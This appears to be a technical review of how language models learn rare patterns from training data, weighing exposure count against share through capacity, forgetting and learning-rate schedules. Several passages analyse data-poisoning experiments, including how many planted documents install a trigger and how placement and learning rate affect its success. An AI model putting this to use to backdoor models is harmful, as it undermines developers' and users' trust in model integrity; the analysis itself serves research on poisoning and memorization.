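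The account doesn't explain why learning was so slow at first. If the junk isn't worth storing, it shouldn't take up capacity, so the delay presumably came from noise or interference in the updates. Even 1,000 exposures with junk, in a run with 80 times as much data, didn't quite match 100 exposures without it, so by this comparison β is at least log 10 / log 80, or 0.53.

Two variations reduced the harm. When the junk kept repeating biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no damage, probably because a model can memorize such a small set almost immediately and then has nothing left to learn from it. When every useful biography began with a special token, 300 exposures with junk were as good as 100 without, which gives a β of about 0.35. So dilution does less harm when something in the text distinguishes the useful examples from the rest, as a trigger phrase does in a poisoning attack.

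### Models that grow with their data

Gu and colleagues give the threshold as a frequency. Turning it into an exposure count for models that grow with their data takes only one more step, but the result is an inference from their formula and not a finding of theirs. The threshold count is the threshold frequency times the amount of data D:

threshold count = f × D ∝ D / M^(1+α)

In compute-optimal training, M grows in proportion to D, and the formula becomes

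threshold count ∝ D / D^(1+α) = D^(−α)

The larger corpus makes the pattern less frequent, but the larger model lowers the frequency needed to learn it by slightly more. If the data grows 20-fold, the threshold count changes by the following factors.

| Growth in model size | With the predicted exponent, 1.283 | With the measured exponent, 1.152 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 20 |
| 4.5-fold | 2.9 | 3.6 |
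| 20-fold | 0.43 | 0.63 |

For a model of fixed size at its limit, β is 1, as the share claim requires. For models that grow in step with their data, β is about −0.28 or −0.15, so the required count falls only slightly.

A constant count in compute-optimal models is therefore not evidence against the share claim. If the smallest model in the main poisoning experiment had needed 240 documents and the largest had needed about 150, based on the measured exponent, the results with 100 and 250 documents would have been the same. But the trigger also took effect after similar numbers of documents when only the amount of data varied, so capacity doesn't seem to have limited how quickly the models learned it.

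The threshold count stays nearly constant only if the exponent is close to 1, and the evidence that it is isn't conclusive. In Gu and colleagues' 32-billion-token mixtures, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn when each biography appeared about once every 107 to 128 million tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model when it appeared once every 360 to 400 million. These two sizes give an exponent of only 0.6 to 0.75, though the larger model had less training for its size, which may have kept its threshold too high. Even with an exponent of 0.7, the threshold count would rise only about 2.5-fold when the data grew 20-fold, far less than it would at a fixed model size.

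Developers often train models on far more data than the compute-optimal rule prescribes. The Olmo run, for example, used about 42 times the amount the rule prescribes for a model of that size. If 100 appearances were just enough for such a model to store a fact in a compute-optimal run, the fact would need about 4,200 in the longer run, provided that capacity is the constraint in both.

### One rule or 250 facts

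The loss saved per bit equals the frequency only for isolated random facts. More generally, if a pattern takes k bits to store and saves s bits of loss each time it comes up, then

loss saved per bit = f × s / k

An isolated fact has s equal to k. A rule can do much better, because the model stores it once and applies it to every example it covers.

Suppose 250 documents all illustrate one rule, which takes 100 bits to store and reduces the loss by 20 bits per document. Another 250 documents each state a different 20-bit fact. Both sets make up the same share of the corpus and can reduce the total loss by the same amount.

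| | One rule in 250 documents | 250 facts in one document each |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Loss saved over the corpus | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Loss saved per bit stored | 50 bits | 1 bit |

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two columns doesn't depend much on them. Each additional document makes the rule more useful without making it larger, whereas each additional fact needs its own space. A simple trigger may also need few bits because the model has already learned most of what the behaviour requires. For example, a model that can write German has to store only the link between the trigger and German.

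Gu and colleagues tested such a rule by adding worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical web pages. They mixed this collection half and half with other web text, so the examples made up less than 0.01% of the training data. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples. It can't have memorized the answers, since there are 10^60 possible lists. A model of the same size had failed to learn biographies that made up 20% of its training data. Accuracy on the rule also stayed low when the model was too small or the examples' share was too low, but the threshold share was thousands of times lower than for biographies.

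We can also very roughly estimate how far the planted trigger was from the capacity limit. The 410-million-parameter model could learn a biography that appeared about once every 380 million tokens. If we extrapolate from this with the measured exponent of 1.152, an ordinary fact would need to appear about 20 times in the training data of the smallest poisoned model and about 13 times in that of the largest. With an exponent of 0.7, it would need to appear about 24 and 61 times. A trigger in 250 documents exceeds all of these figures, even if it is worth no more per bit than an isolated fact, whereas 250 facts that appear once each are far below them. By these estimates 100 documents were also enough, so their failure to plant the trigger must have had another cause, such as the distance the parameters had to move.

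The passages in Wei and colleagues' memorization study are more like isolated facts. For their 8-billion-parameter model, the measured exponent implies a threshold of about 9 copies in the smaller corpus and 43 in the larger. Both are within the range of copy counts they tested, so limited capacity could explain part of why dilution reduced memorization. But the theory predicts a sudden switch for equally common facts, whereas memorization in those models increased gradually with the number of copies. The models also had far more parameters, and far fewer tokens per parameter, than the small model that learned nothing from 3,000 exposures, so they may not have been near their capacity limit.

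## What happens between one exposure and the next?

A model with enough capacity for a rare pattern can still fail to learn it, because it may forget part of what it learned from one exposure before the next. The formula for learning speed left out this forgetting. If the model forgets a little at every update, spreading 250 exposures over a longer run makes it forget more between them, so dilution harms learning even without noise or a shortage of capacity.

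### A model of gain and loss

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, describe this balance with two rules. A pattern has a strength w, which starts at 0 and equals 1 once the model has learned the pattern fully. Each exposure closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, and each training step removes a fraction d of the strength:

at an exposure: w becomes w + η(1 − w)

at every step: w becomes (1 − d)w

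Here η is the gain per exposure and not the optimizer's learning rate. Suppose the pattern appears in a share p of the steps. For small d, the strength rises by ηp(1 − w) per step on average and falls by dw. The two cancel at

steady strength = ηp / (d + ηp)

A run may end before the strength gets that far. After N steps with n exposures, spread evenly, it is approximately

strength = ηn / (ηn + dN) × (1 − e^(−ηn − dN))

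The product dN measures how much forgetting happens over the whole run. If dN is far below 1, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−ηn), which depends only on the count. If dN is far above 1, the bracket is close to 1 and the strength has reached its steady level, which depends only on the share.

For example, let each exposure close 2% of the gap (η = 0.02), and spread 250 exposures over either 100,000 or 2 million steps. The final strengths are:

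| Fraction lost per step | 100,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 | 0.20 |

A gain that shrinks by a fraction of 10⁻⁵ per step lasts for roughly 100,000 steps. The shorter run fits entirely within that time. In the longer run, the exposures come 8,000 steps apart, so only about a dozen fall within the last 100,000 steps, and most of the earlier ones have almost no remaining effect.

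The same formula gives the number of exposures needed to reach a strength of 0.5, again with a loss of 10⁻⁵ per step.

| Steps in the run | Required count | β, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37 | |
| 100,000 | 63 | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 500 | 0.90 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 1.00 |

So for the same pattern, the count claim can hold in short runs and the share claim in long ones, with only the length of training changed. Long runs also have a minimum share. A pattern that appears in fewer than one in 2,000 steps has a steady strength below 0.5 and never reaches the standard.

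The one-parameter example in the end-point argument led to almost the same expression. If the pull of the ordinary data, with curvature h, is the only cause of forgetting, then d equals ηh and the steady strength is p / (h + p). Forgetting can also have other causes.

### The model in a small network

Gao and colleagues also trained a small network on 512 arbitrary pairs of inputs and labels, some far more frequent than others. They controlled forgetting through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update. Without weight decay, the network retained all the rare pairs they tracked. When weight decay removed 1.2% per update, it retained about 1% of them at their original frequency and 82% when they were 3.4 times as frequent. At 2.1% per update, it retained none at either frequency.

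A second experiment kept each pair's exposure count the same and changed only the order. The researchers placed extra repetitions of a quarter of the pairs at the beginning of training, throughout it, or at the end. With weight decay at 1.2%, the average probability of the right label for these pairs was 0.42 when the repetitions came early, 0.64 when they were spread out, and 0.72 when they came late. Without weight decay, early and late repetition differed by only 0.02. Late repetition left the other pairs with a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.51 when the repetitions came early.

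The equation predicted numbers less well. It implies that the frequency a pair needs rises in proportion to the forgetting rate, but in the network it rose with roughly the third power of that rate. The equation therefore helps us understand why there are two regimes, but we can't use it to predict where a large language model passes from one to the other. For that we need measurements of how language models forget.

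### How quickly language models lose facts

An early study by Chang and colleagues has the most detailed measurements for single facts. They trained partly trained OLMo models further on passages of invented facts, some of which appeared ten times, once every 100 updates. They then continued with ordinary text for another 1,500 updates and tracked how much of the gain in log probability remained.

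Each repetition added a similar amount, apart from the first, which added the most. After the last one, the fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, each tenfold increase in updates erased about 25 percentage points of the original gain on the exact sentences. (This assumes base-10 logarithms, which the published totals require.) With paraphrases, the figure was 21 points. Identical copies produced a larger gain at first, but 1,000 updates after the last exposure, the two methods were at a similar level.

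By extending the straight line to zero, Chang and colleagues estimate that this model would lose the whole gain after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. They conclude that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the gains from a fact never accumulate, no matter how long training goes on. But 25,000 updates is about 17 times as long as the period they observed. They note that the real threshold would depend on the fact, for instance on how many related or conflicting facts the corpus contains.

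Batch size had a large effect on this estimate. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the point of total loss came after about 2.8 billion tokens, 1/37 as many as with the larger batches. Most of the difference disappears if we count updates instead of tokens, because smaller batches mean more updates for the same text. Total loss comes after about 10,700 updates with the small batches and 25,000 with the large ones. Forgetting seems to follow the number of updates more closely than the amount of text. A developer who enlarges the batch along with the corpus may therefore avoid much of the forgetting that dilution would otherwise cause.

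### Early and late exposures

Models can forget a text over the course of a run, so it matters when the exposures come. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing with six Hubble models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, with the inserted texts confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. Its checkpoints showed that it had begun to memorize the texts but lost them once the exposures stopped. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout the run.

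Neither the count nor the share over the whole corpus can explain this, because both stayed the same. The result fits the measurements of single facts fairly well. By a straight-line estimate, an OLMo model of the same size completely forgets exact sentences after 40 to 60 billion tokens, and the Hubble model trained on another 75 billion after the first quarter of its run. A run of 100 billion tokens is evidently long enough for forgetting to matter for passages and biographies in a model of this size, so it is less surprising that dilution reduced memorization. The learning rate also changed over the run, so forgetting may not explain all of the advantage of late exposure.

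The planted triggers fade too, but the evidence covers a shorter period. Once the language-switching trigger worked almost every time in the half-trained Pythia model, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier batches. In one run it fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 updates. They draw no general rule from these differences because they had only three such runs. The model may also have learned the trigger more strongly in some runs than in others before the clean training began, which a success rate near 100% would not show.

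In the largest model poisoned from scratch, the planted documents came about once per billion tokens. If the gain from each document faded at the pace seen in the Pythia test, much of it should have survived until the next one. But for the count claim to hold, gains from the beginning of the run have to last until its end, up to 260 billion tokens later in that model. Whether they do depends on how forgetting of the trigger continues beyond the longest period anyone has measured.

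### Does forgetting slow down?

Exponential forgetting removes the same fraction of what is left in every step, so almost nothing remains after a few multiples of 1/d steps. Under a power law, the fraction left after t steps is proportional to t^(−a), and forgetting becomes slower and slower. To see what this does to dilution, we can add up what remains of all past exposures at a fixed share p. (For simplicity, this leaves out the shrinking of the gap as the model learns.)

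exponential: total = ηp / d

power law with a below 1: total = ηpN^(1−a) / (1 − a) = ηnN^(−a) / (1 − a)

With exponential forgetting, the total stops growing once the run is long enough. Any given standard then has a definite minimum share, and a pattern below it never qualifies. With a power law the total keeps growing at every share, so there is no such minimum. Diluting the pattern only weakens it gradually, and the required count grows as N^a, which means that β equals a. (If a is above 1, old exposures fade so fast that the total levels off here too.)

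Chang and colleagues call their result a power law, but they fitted a straight line that reaches zero at a finite time, which implies a minimum share. The two are hard to tell apart in their data. Between 10 and 1,000 updates, the line falls from about 85% to 35%, and a power law with an exponent of about 0.2 falls by the same factor. The curves differ mainly beyond the measured range, where the difference matters most for β.

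As a rough illustration, if every model forgot at the same rate per token as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the required number of exposures would grow by the following factors in the main poisoning and memorization experiments.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Straight line to zero | Power law, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, 600M parameters | 6 to 24 billion | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Poisoning, 2B parameters | 20 to 80 billion | 2.1 | 1.3 |
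| Poisoning, 600M to 13B parameters | 12 to 260 billion | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Memorization, 8B parameters | 100 to 500 billion | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The poisoning runs at fixed model size gave overlapping results, so the required count probably did not double, but variation between random seeds could easily hide an increase of 1.3 times. The poisoning results therefore fit the power law better than the straight line, unless models forget a trigger more slowly than they forget facts. For ordinary text, the size of the shift between Hubble's memorization curves could help show which of the two fits better.

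Other experiments also suggest that forgetting slows down. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that when a model with 600 million parameters learned one task after another, its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times as fast in the first updates on new tasks as it did later.

One possible reason is that several processes run at once at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the omitted rules. But when their input used an omitted rule, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed the same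 two stages.

The two stages also depended differently on the learning rate. The time until the models stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as we would expect if the gradient pushes steadily in one direction. The time until they lost the underlying knowledge was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is typical of a random walk. Luo and colleagues attribute this slow stage to noise that accumulates in the parameters. Weight decay made the models lose the knowledge sooner, and a penalty that held the parameters near their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss.

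A sum of several exponential decays can look like a power law for a long time, because the fast ones finish first. Eventually only the slowest is left, and the decay becomes exponential. If this happens in large models, there is still a minimum share, but it may be far lower than we would estimate from an experiment of a few thousand updates.

### Memory windows and planned repetition

In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model remembers ordinary text that it has seen only once. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeating any. At various points in the run, they compared the loss on text the model had already seen with the loss on unseen text. The advantage of the seen text was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model had read it, and most of it disappeared between 1 and 5 billion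 tokens. They call this period the memorization window.

With a constant learning rate, this model's forgetting curve was the same at every checkpoint from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens, even though the model improved over that span. This supports using a single curve for a whole run. The window is much shorter than the 105 billion tokens estimated for the OLMo model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the OLMo model was 70 times as large and had seen each passage ten times in quick succession.

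A model can forget a text and still keep some of what it learned from it. Zuo and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on a limited dataset. When 4 billion tokens separated repeats of a text, the loss on unseen text fell as fast as it did with entirely new data. The model had mostly forgotten the individual texts but kept accumulating what they had in common. If the same holds for a rare rule, many different examples of it could add up even when the gaps are too long for the model to remember any single one. A model can learn a password or a phone number only from copies of that same password or number.

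In another experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 800 million tokens of mathematical problems, with web text in between. When each cycle had 850 million tokens, accuracy on a separate mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes through the problems. With 1.6 billion tokens per cycle, it peaked after about 175, and doubling the cycle again made little difference. Dilution can therefore help when the aim is general skill, because it keeps the model from memorizing the examples too closely. However, longer cycles also contained a larger proportion of web text, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of that proportion from the effect of the interval.

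Developers who update finished models have a practical reason to ask whether better timing can replace additional exposures. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of two models on new text and devoted up to 20% of each batch to old text. They chose the old examples either at random or with a scheduling algorithm designed for human learners. Under the algorithm, an example that the model predicts badly returns at the next step, while one that it still predicts well returns after a longer interval, typically two and a half times the last one.

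The smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, answered 54.3% of questions about the old Wikipedia text correctly before the update. Its accuracy fell to 11.7% after training on new text alone, to 25.2% with random repetition of old examples, and to 49.0% with scheduled repetition. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the four figures were 50.2%, 43.0%, 46.2% and 51.6%. Repeating the old examples that the smaller model predicted worst gave it 27.4%, so concentrating on difficult examples doesn't explain the benefit of the schedule.

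This result suggests that the timing of exposures can matter a great deal even when the old text has the same overall share, though there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The questions were multiple-choice in the style of MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so the smaller model's accuracy of 11.7% suggests that it had partly lost the ability to answer in the right format. Scheduled repetition also worked far better with 20% old text than with 5% or 35%, which both left accuracy below 24%, and it's hard to see why more old text should make a model forget more of it. The schedule also fills unused places for old text with new text and vice versa, so the actual shares may have differed from the planned ones.

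### Patterns that nothing else in the data touches

A model might forget a pattern more slowly if the pattern's inputs occur nowhere else. Much forgetting comes from interference, in which updates for other patterns change the same parameters. If no other text contains a trigger phrase, no gradient directly weakens the model's response to it. In the model of gain and loss, d is then small, so the pattern stays much longer in the regime where the number of exposures determines whether it is learned.

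But d isn't zero even for such a pattern. Other updates still move the parameters at random, and weight decay shrinks them regardless of their function. In AdamW, each update removes a fraction of a parameter's value equal to the learning rate times a coefficient, commonly 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a parameter without gradients to restore it would lose nearly two thirds of its value in about 33,000 updates. The Olmo run had about 1.4 million updates, although its learning rate was below the peak for much of that time. The effect on the model's output may be weaker, because many networks rescale their internal signals, but over a run of this length even a completely isolated pattern could fade between exposures.

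The experiments with the artificial grammar come close to testing slower forgetting. During fine-tuning, the models quickly lost their tendency to produce deleted rules, which the data contradicted by always using the kept rules instead. They lost the ability to interpret deleted rules very slowly, and no example contradicted that ability, because those rules never appeared in the text. Both had been common in pretraining, however, so this doesn't show how long a model would keep something it had seen only a few hundred times.

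Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that the finished Pythia models could continue word for word. They separated rare passages, with at most five copies in the training data, from more common ones. For checkpoints throughout training, they calculated whether an update on other data would raise or lower the loss on each passage.

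Updates on other data increasingly pushed the model in the wrong direction on the frequently repeated passages, so it seems to have needed the repetitions to undo that effect. On the rare passages, the average effect of these updates was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model can keep the rare passages without further copies because they occupy directions that other training hardly affects.

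The finding is consistent with slower forgetting when there is no interference, but doesn't establish it. The researchers selected passages that the model still remembered at the end, which excludes any rare passage that interference had erased. Rare passages that the model had not memorized also showed an average effect near zero, so freedom from interference can't be sufficient for memorization. The memorized passages differed in that an update on the passage itself was better aligned with the direction that lowers its loss (0.25, compared with 0.18 for the others, where 1 is perfect alignment). All of these passages consisted mostly of natural English, not of inputs that occur nowhere else.

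To test this directly, an experimenter could teach two copies of the same model the same response, using a unique trigger for one and a common phrase for the other, until both had learned it equally well. They could then continue training both copies on the same clean text and compare how quickly the response faded in each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so slower forgetting of unique patterns is still a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the poisoning results.

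## How does the learning-rate schedule change the value of an exposure?

The formula for learning speed assumed a single learning rate for the whole run. Real runs change the rate during training, so two exposures to the same text can move the parameters by very different amounts. Adding data also shifts exposures to other points of the schedule, but the count law still holds as long as the exposures are spread evenly and the schedule stretches to fit the longer run.

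### Common schedules

Most runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. A constant schedule then stays at the peak, while linear decay comes down in a straight line. Cosine decay falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. If x is the completed fraction of the run and the rate ends at zero, the formulas are:

linear: rate = peak × (1 − x)

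cosine: rate = peak × (1 + cos πx) / 2

A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, describes a variant with an extra drop. The rate rose to 0.0025 over 6,000 updates, stayed there for 40,000, dropped to 0.0005, then fell linearly to zero over the last 10% of the 715,000 updates.

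Engineers lower the learning rate during training because large steps keep the parameters from settling. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to travelling along a river valley. At a high rate, the model moves along the river but stays up on the slopes. When the rate falls, the model sinks to the valley floor and the loss drops quickly. But *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if pretraining had kept the rate constant after warm-up instead of lowering it.

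### A weighted count

In plain gradient descent, an exposure moves the pattern's parameter in proportion to the learning rate at that moment. We can therefore replace the raw count with a weighted one:

weighted count = sum over all exposures of (current rate / peak rate)

An exposure at half the peak learning rate counts as half an exposure. The model learns the pattern when the weighted count reaches cB/η, where η is now the peak rate. Adam rescales its updates, but its steps are still proportional to the learning rate, so the same weights apply.

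*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses a continuous version of this count. In its simplified model, a special kind of data trains some features that ordinary web text leaves alone. Apart from gradient noise, the error in such a feature shrinks by a factor of

e^(−hR)

where h is the curvature of the special data's loss along that feature. R adds up the learning rates of all updates, each multiplied by the special data's share of the batch. Many exposures at a low rate and a few at a high rate have the same effect if R is the same.

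In the MiniLingua run, an exposure on the first learning-rate plateau would count five times as much as one on the second. If a text appeared at regular intervals, the first 46,000 updates (6% of the run) would contribute a quarter of its weighted count, and the last 10% of the run would contribute about 4%.

Now suppose that a developer adds data and stretches the same schedule over the longer run. With evenly spread exposures, the weighted count is n times the average height of the schedule relative to its peak. That average is 1 for a constant rate and 1/2 for linear or cosine decay to zero, and stretching the curve sideways doesn't change it. Under cosine decay, 250 exposures have a weighted count of 125 in a run of 100,000 updates and also in a run of 2 million. The required raw count is twice what it would be at a constant rate, but it is the same in every corpus, so β is still 0. (A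 warm-up of fixed length takes up less of a longer run, which makes a small difference.)

The amount of clean data again had little effect on success when Souly and colleagues repeated their Llama fine-tuning with a linearly falling rate, which fits this argument. The argument also applies to Hubble. Its longer runs used the same peak rate and general schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why dilution reduced memorization there.

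### What changes the weighted count

Exposures that all come at one end of the run have a different average weight from evenly spread ones. Ignoring warm-up, the average weights are:

| Schedule | First fifth of the run | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

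The count law fails if bunched exposures fall in a different part of the schedule as the run gets longer. Suppose a developer always adds certain documents during the last 1,000 updates. Under linear decay to zero, doubling the length of the run halves the average rate over those updates, so the required count doubles and β is 1. Under cosine decay to zero, the average rate falls to a quarter, so the required count quadruples and β is 2.

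A lower peak rate for larger models has a similar effect. Halder and colleagues halved the peak rate between their smallest and largest models. If the data grew in proportion to model size, that alone would give a β of about 0.3. The real effect may be smaller, because more parameters contribute to each output in a larger model, so a smaller change in each can have the same result.

Weight decay complicates the picture further. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat a model trained with AdamW as a weighted average of all its updates. The weight of update i is

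ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × …

where λ is the weight-decay coefficient and the product runs over all later updates. Late updates have a small weight because the rate is low, and early ones because weight decay has had longer to shrink them. How fast early updates fade depends on the timescale

τ = 1 / (ηλT)

where T is the number of updates. It is roughly the fraction of the run over which the model averages its updates.

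A longer run can also weaken each exposure in this way. Suppose the learning rate decays linearly to zero and τ is 0.3, about the value in one of Bergsma and colleagues' sets of models. If the run becomes five times as long and nothing else changes, τ falls to 0.06. By the formula, the average contribution of an evenly spread exposure then falls to a quarter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.87. If the developer also divides the weight-decay coefficient by five, τ doesn't change and β returns to 0. So the count law holds only if the developer reduces weight decay in proportion when stretching the learning-rate schedule. However, an exposure's contribution to the parameters is only a rough guide to what a model remembers.

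### Does a lower rate require proportionally more exposures?

According to the formula, the required count is inversely proportional to the learning rate η. The best test is the GPT-3.5 Turbo series in which Souly and colleagues varied the learning-rate multiplier of OpenAI's fine-tuning service between 1 and 16. The model needed 90 planted examples at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest, a factor of 4.5 instead of 16. Because they tested counts in steps of 10, the true factor could be anywhere between about 4 and 9, still far below 16. With the measured factor of 4.5, the required count is roughly proportional to 1/η^0.54.

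One possible reason is that the model needs a minimum number of different examples at any learning rate. It has to see the trigger with several questions before it can tell what they have in common, and a bigger step on one example doesn't provide that information. The two measurements fit

required count = 15 + 75 / multiplier

but two points will fit any formula with two adjustable numbers. Souly and colleagues' main experiments used a multiplier of 2, for which this formula gives 53 examples and the power law 62. The observed range was 50 to 90, so both are possible.

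Large steps may also be less efficient, because the slope of the loss is a reliable guide only near the current parameters, and a step 16 times as long can overshoot. A higher rate also makes the ordinary examples move the parameters further, which speeds up forgetting. If gain and forgetting both rise in proportion to the rate, the pattern's steady strength in a long run doesn't depend on the rate.

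OpenAI doesn't disclose the fine-tuning method, the base learning rate or the schedule. Souly and colleagues point out that the service may train only a small set of added parameters. In their Llama experiments, where they controlled the settings, lower constant learning rates required more planted examples.

Their Pythia experiments show less dependence on the rate. In the test where checkpoints from updates 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 all learned the trigger within four batches, all three used the rate from update 142,000, the lowest of the three. They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate, and all three needed roughly the same number of batches as before, though the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. With a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the rate at update 35,000 would be almost nine times the rate at update 142,000, so if learning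 per example were strictly proportional to the rate, the earliest checkpoint would have needed less than one batch. However, a batch of 1,024 planted examples is a coarse unit and may hide a difference in how many examples the model needed.

### Early, late or spread out

Souly and colleagues also varied where the planted examples came in Llama's fine-tuning data. Spreading them evenly worked best. Placing them all at the end worked about as well with 100 or more planted examples, but failed with small numbers. The weighted count doesn't predict this difference, because at a constant learning rate it gives every exposure the same weight. When the planted examples came at the end, it took more of them in a dataset of 10,000 than in one of 1,000, so the clean examples that came first apparently made the trigger harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

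Their statements about early placement don't agree. They write in the text that 20 planted examples were enough when placed at the start of training but not at the end, yet in their chart captions for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples they call early placement "mostly ineffective". In a longer test, success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many planted examples had come first. Perhaps 20 early examples leave a partial effect that further training gradually removes, but early placement is clearly unreliable.

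With a linearly falling learning rate, placing the planted examples late mostly failed, and here the weighted count explains why. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 planted examples and their 100 matching refusals fill the last 2%. If the rate falls to zero, its average over that stretch is 1% of the starting value, so the 100 planted examples count for about as much as one at the full rate. Spread evenly, they would count for 50. Placing them early also mostly failed, even though those exposures had nearly full weight, probably because the model later forgot what it had learned from them.

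A study from OpenAI separates the two influences more clearly. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, inserted canaries, which are artificial records that each contain a secret code. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions and included 64 canaries, each of which appeared eight times. All eight appearances fell in the first, middle or last fifth of training. Afterwards they ranked the true four-digit code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model gave it. Converted from the study's logarithmic scores, the median ranks were about:

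| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 780 | 23 | 1 |
| Cosine decay | 23 | 35 | 4,000 |

A code that the model hadn't learned at all would rank around 5,000. With a constant rate, later exposures worked better because the model had less time to forget them. With cosine decay, late exposures had almost no effect. The early ones had nearly full weight, and the shrinking updates that followed erased less of them. (The two training recipes were each chosen for good performance on the task, so the rows may differ in more than the shape of the schedule.)

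Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested spacing, using models that locate items on a computer screen and showing them each code only twice. The later the second appearance came, the worse all four models remembered the code under cosine decay, and the better they remembered it under a constant rate. A 7-billion-parameter model under cosine decay also remembered codes better when the two appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart. This result doesn't show that spacing itself helps, because the wider gap puts the first appearance at a higher learning rate. If the second appearance comes at 95% of the run, the pair with the wider gap has about 14 times the weighted count of the other.

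Neither the raw nor the weighted count explains another result from the same study. With a constant learning rate, GPT-OSS-20B barely learned the codes when every canary appeared four times. When the run also included canaries that appeared more often, the median code with four appearances ranked first. The frequent canaries may have taught the model the general task of recalling a code from a customer's name, which would leave less to learn from each of the others.

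The effect of an exposure's timing is less clear in training on natural text. The Hubble models best memorized texts from the last quarter of training, and Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, also found no sign that late exposures contribute little to learning. They trained models on English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things appeared in the text used for each update. Every 20,000 updates, they tested a model with 1 billion parameters on facts from the text it had just been trained on. The last interval produced the most newly learned facts, even though the cosine learning-rate schedule alone would predict the fewest.

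This doesn't rule out the weighted count. Many of the facts had probably appeared in earlier intervals too, so a few weak exposures could have been enough for the model to start answering correctly. The falling rate also reduces noise in the parameters, which could bring out knowledge the model already had. The timing also varied by topic, with learning peaking in the last interval for facts about countries but one interval earlier for facts about religion.

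### Saving the best data for last

Developers face the same trade-off in deciding when to use their best data. Many save it for the end so that the model has less time to forget it, but the learning rate is also lowest then. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as an implicit importance weight on each example. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from worst to best.

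With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text. Most of this advantage disappeared under cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedules, and it shrank further as the decay became longer or ended at a lower rate. Ending the decay at about a third of the peak rate restored the benefit, as did keeping the rate constant and averaging the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. With that averaging, sorting raised the mean benchmark score from 49.9 to 51.0. With the usual warmup-stable-decay schedule, sorting lowered it from 50.6 to 50.3.

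The more recent *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports that changing the learning-rate schedule reversed which placement of mathematical text worked better. A model with 630 million parameters, already pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text, trained on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. At a constant rate, it did best on mathematics when all the mathematical text came at the end. When the rate fell throughout this stage, it did better if that text came earlier, mixed with web text. In all 19 comparisons of when to start the decay, including some with a larger model, it was best to keep the rate high after the mathematical text first appeared and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of the training that remained from that point.

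*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction on a smaller scale. Using more curated data in the last 10% of training helped with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but with a cosine schedule the score was slightly lower than without the extra data.

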